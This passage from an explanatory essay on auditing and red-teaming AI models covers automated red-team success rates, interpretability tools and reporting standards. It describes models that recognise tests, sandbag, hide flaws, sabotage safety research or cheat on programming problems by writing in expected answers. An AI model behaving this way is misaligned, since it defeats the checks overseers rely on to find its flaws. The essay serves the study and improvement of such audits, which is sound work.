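| qwen2.5-coder:14b | 25 | 69 |

With a success rate of 25%, three runs have a 42% chance of all failing, and a tester who stopped there might report that the last model couldn't succeed. GPT-4o-mini almost never repeated a strategy, so a defender who had studied a few of its attacks would have seen only a small part of what it might try.

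Claude's result also shows how a fault in the test can look like a property of the model. Anthropic's service was overloaded during the experiment, which cut short 39 of the 100 runs. In an earlier draft, Erdem had counted the error messages as safety refusals. The other 61 runs all succeeded, so Claude might have come first if the service had worked normally. Claude also chose words more randomly than the other models, because Erdem's software had left that setting at its default. The software nudged all four models when they got stuck and asked them again if they refused at the start. The rates therefore measure each model combined with that software. All four models are also old by the standards of late 2026.

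Running two automated systems separately can help estimate how many flaws both have missed. Suppose one finds 40 distinct flaws and the other 30, with 12 in common. The second system found 12 of the first one's 40, or 30%. If it finds 30% of all flaws, there are about 100 in total, of which the two systems have found 58 and missed about 42. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate will be too low if both systems tend to find the same easy flaws, which is likely when they use the same underlying model.

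A successful automated red team would find planted flaws that its developers had never seen as well as good human testers do, raise no more false alarms, and perform about equally well on each run. Its developers would need to report how much its results varied across many runs. Even with 100 runs, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

### Evidence from inside the model

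A model that recognises a test may behave well in every transcript. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, might reveal problems that the transcripts don't show. Some methods translate the model's activity at an intermediate stage of its computation into words. Sparse autoencoders break the activity down into features that a person can often name, such as "AI regulation". Probes are simple classifiers trained on examples of internal activity to recognise a state such as deception.

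By late 2026, interpretability had become part of some real audits. Anthropic's investigator agent, which can use interpretability tools, helped audit Claude Opus 4 in 2025. For the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity for evaluation awareness that the model had not put into words. This may be the most valuable use of interpretability so far, because transcripts alone can't provide that information. OpenAI did not reach its agreement with Goodfire to study the internals of OpenAI's models until November 2026.

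The auditing games give mixed evidence on how much these methods add. Anthropic found that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to its agent's success in the Marks game. In AuditBench, however, tools that only send prompts did better overall than interpretability tools. For example, the investigator found a bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 of 16 with each of two prompting tools. On the models trained most thoroughly not to confess, the investigator did slightly worse on average with interpretability tools than with chat alone.

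Part of the difficulty is turning a clue into a conclusion. One model in AuditBench cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder gave the investigator a good clue, a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator went on to ask general questions about coding. In the sandbagging game, probes correctly indicated deception in one underperforming model across many tests, but double negatives also triggered them, so the testers could not tell how far to trust the probes.

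An internal signal needs stricter checking than a transcript, because a reader can't tell by looking at it whether it is labelled correctly. Researchers can test the tool that reads the signal on a model with a known flaw and on one without it. They can also change the internal activity and see whether behaviour changes as predicted. Minder and colleagues did this by removing the trace they had found. The models then did worse on the fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text, which is evidence that they were using the trace. Comparing the tool with plain prompting shows whether the tool was necessary.

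The person or program that interprets the signal should not know the answer. Szablewski and colleagues had one model guess the quirk from a tool's output and a second model, which knew the quirk, grade the guess. For two of their four tools, they skipped the guess and scored the output directly, which is an easier test because relevant words are easy to spot once you know the answer. Similarly, Taylor and colleagues tried some methods only after their game had ended, and they do not treat the promising results from some of these as strong evidence that the testers could have won with them.

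The decisive test would be a blind game in which testers fixed their tools and alarm thresholds in advance. One group would have the best prompting tools, and another would have the same tools plus access to the model's internals. If the second group caught more hidden flaws, including flaws planted by unfamiliar methods, with no more false alarms, that would justify using internal evidence in a safety case. It would also be persuasive if a tool predicted a failure nobody had yet observed and testers then produced it with an ordinary prompt, because that flaw would be natural rather than planted.

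Real audits need that extra sensitivity. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and disagreed with the company mainly over how sensitive its alignment assessment was. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and thought there might be more. It recommended investigating more deeply both evaluation awareness and reasoning in which a model disguises its intentions.

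### What a published exercise should state

Outsiders can repeat or assess a red-teaming exercise only if its organisers publish enough about it. Feffer and colleagues asked for reports to cover at least the resources, goals, fixes and other evaluations. The errors and gaps in later exercises suggest that reports should cover more than that.

| What to state | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The exact version tested, its settings, and which safeguards were on | A result for a bare model may not apply to the product |
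| The threat model and the testers' access | They determine which claims the result can support |
| Hours, people, computing power and number of attempts | Finding nothing in an afternoon means little |
| How testers chose the prompts, and a sample of them | Harmless or repetitive prompts distort the rate |
| The rule for success and the number of tries per goal | The best of 50 tries is not comparable with one |
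| The judge and its measured error rates | Readers can then correct the rate |
| Raw counts, including failed and interrupted runs | A broken connection can look like a refusal |
| The testers' record on known flawed and clean models | It shows how much a clean result should count |
| Repairs, and who retested them | The tested version may not be the released one |
| What the developer removed from the report, and who paid | Readers can judge the testers' independence |

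Little of this would help an attacker, since organisers can describe how they chose the prompts without printing the dangerous ones.

Research papers already cover much of the list. Taylor and colleagues state the hours for each phase and have released their models. Treutlein and colleagues give the number of transcripts and the time limit, and name the auditor. Government testers have also begun to publish their methods. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) describe how the UK AI Security Institute tests whether a model acting as a research assistant in a simulated AI company will sabotage safety research. They tested four models this way and examined how well the models could tell the test from real use.

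The 2026 system cards include some of these items. The GPT-5.6 card gives the estimated rate of harassment violations and the kind of conversation that rate covers. The GPT-6 Astra card gives the size of OpenAI's coding simulation and discloses the supply-chain attacks that outside evaluators saw. The Claude Mythos 5.2 card reports how often the model seemed to recognise a test but, as cheema complained, includes little about how much this mattered.

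None of those figures is a detection rate for the testers. Anthropic has shown that it can measure such a rate, at least roughly, because Treutlein and colleagues tested a light version of its pre-release audit. A system card could report the result of a similar test next to the findings for the new model, along with the number of flawed and clean models used and how well the flaws were hidden.
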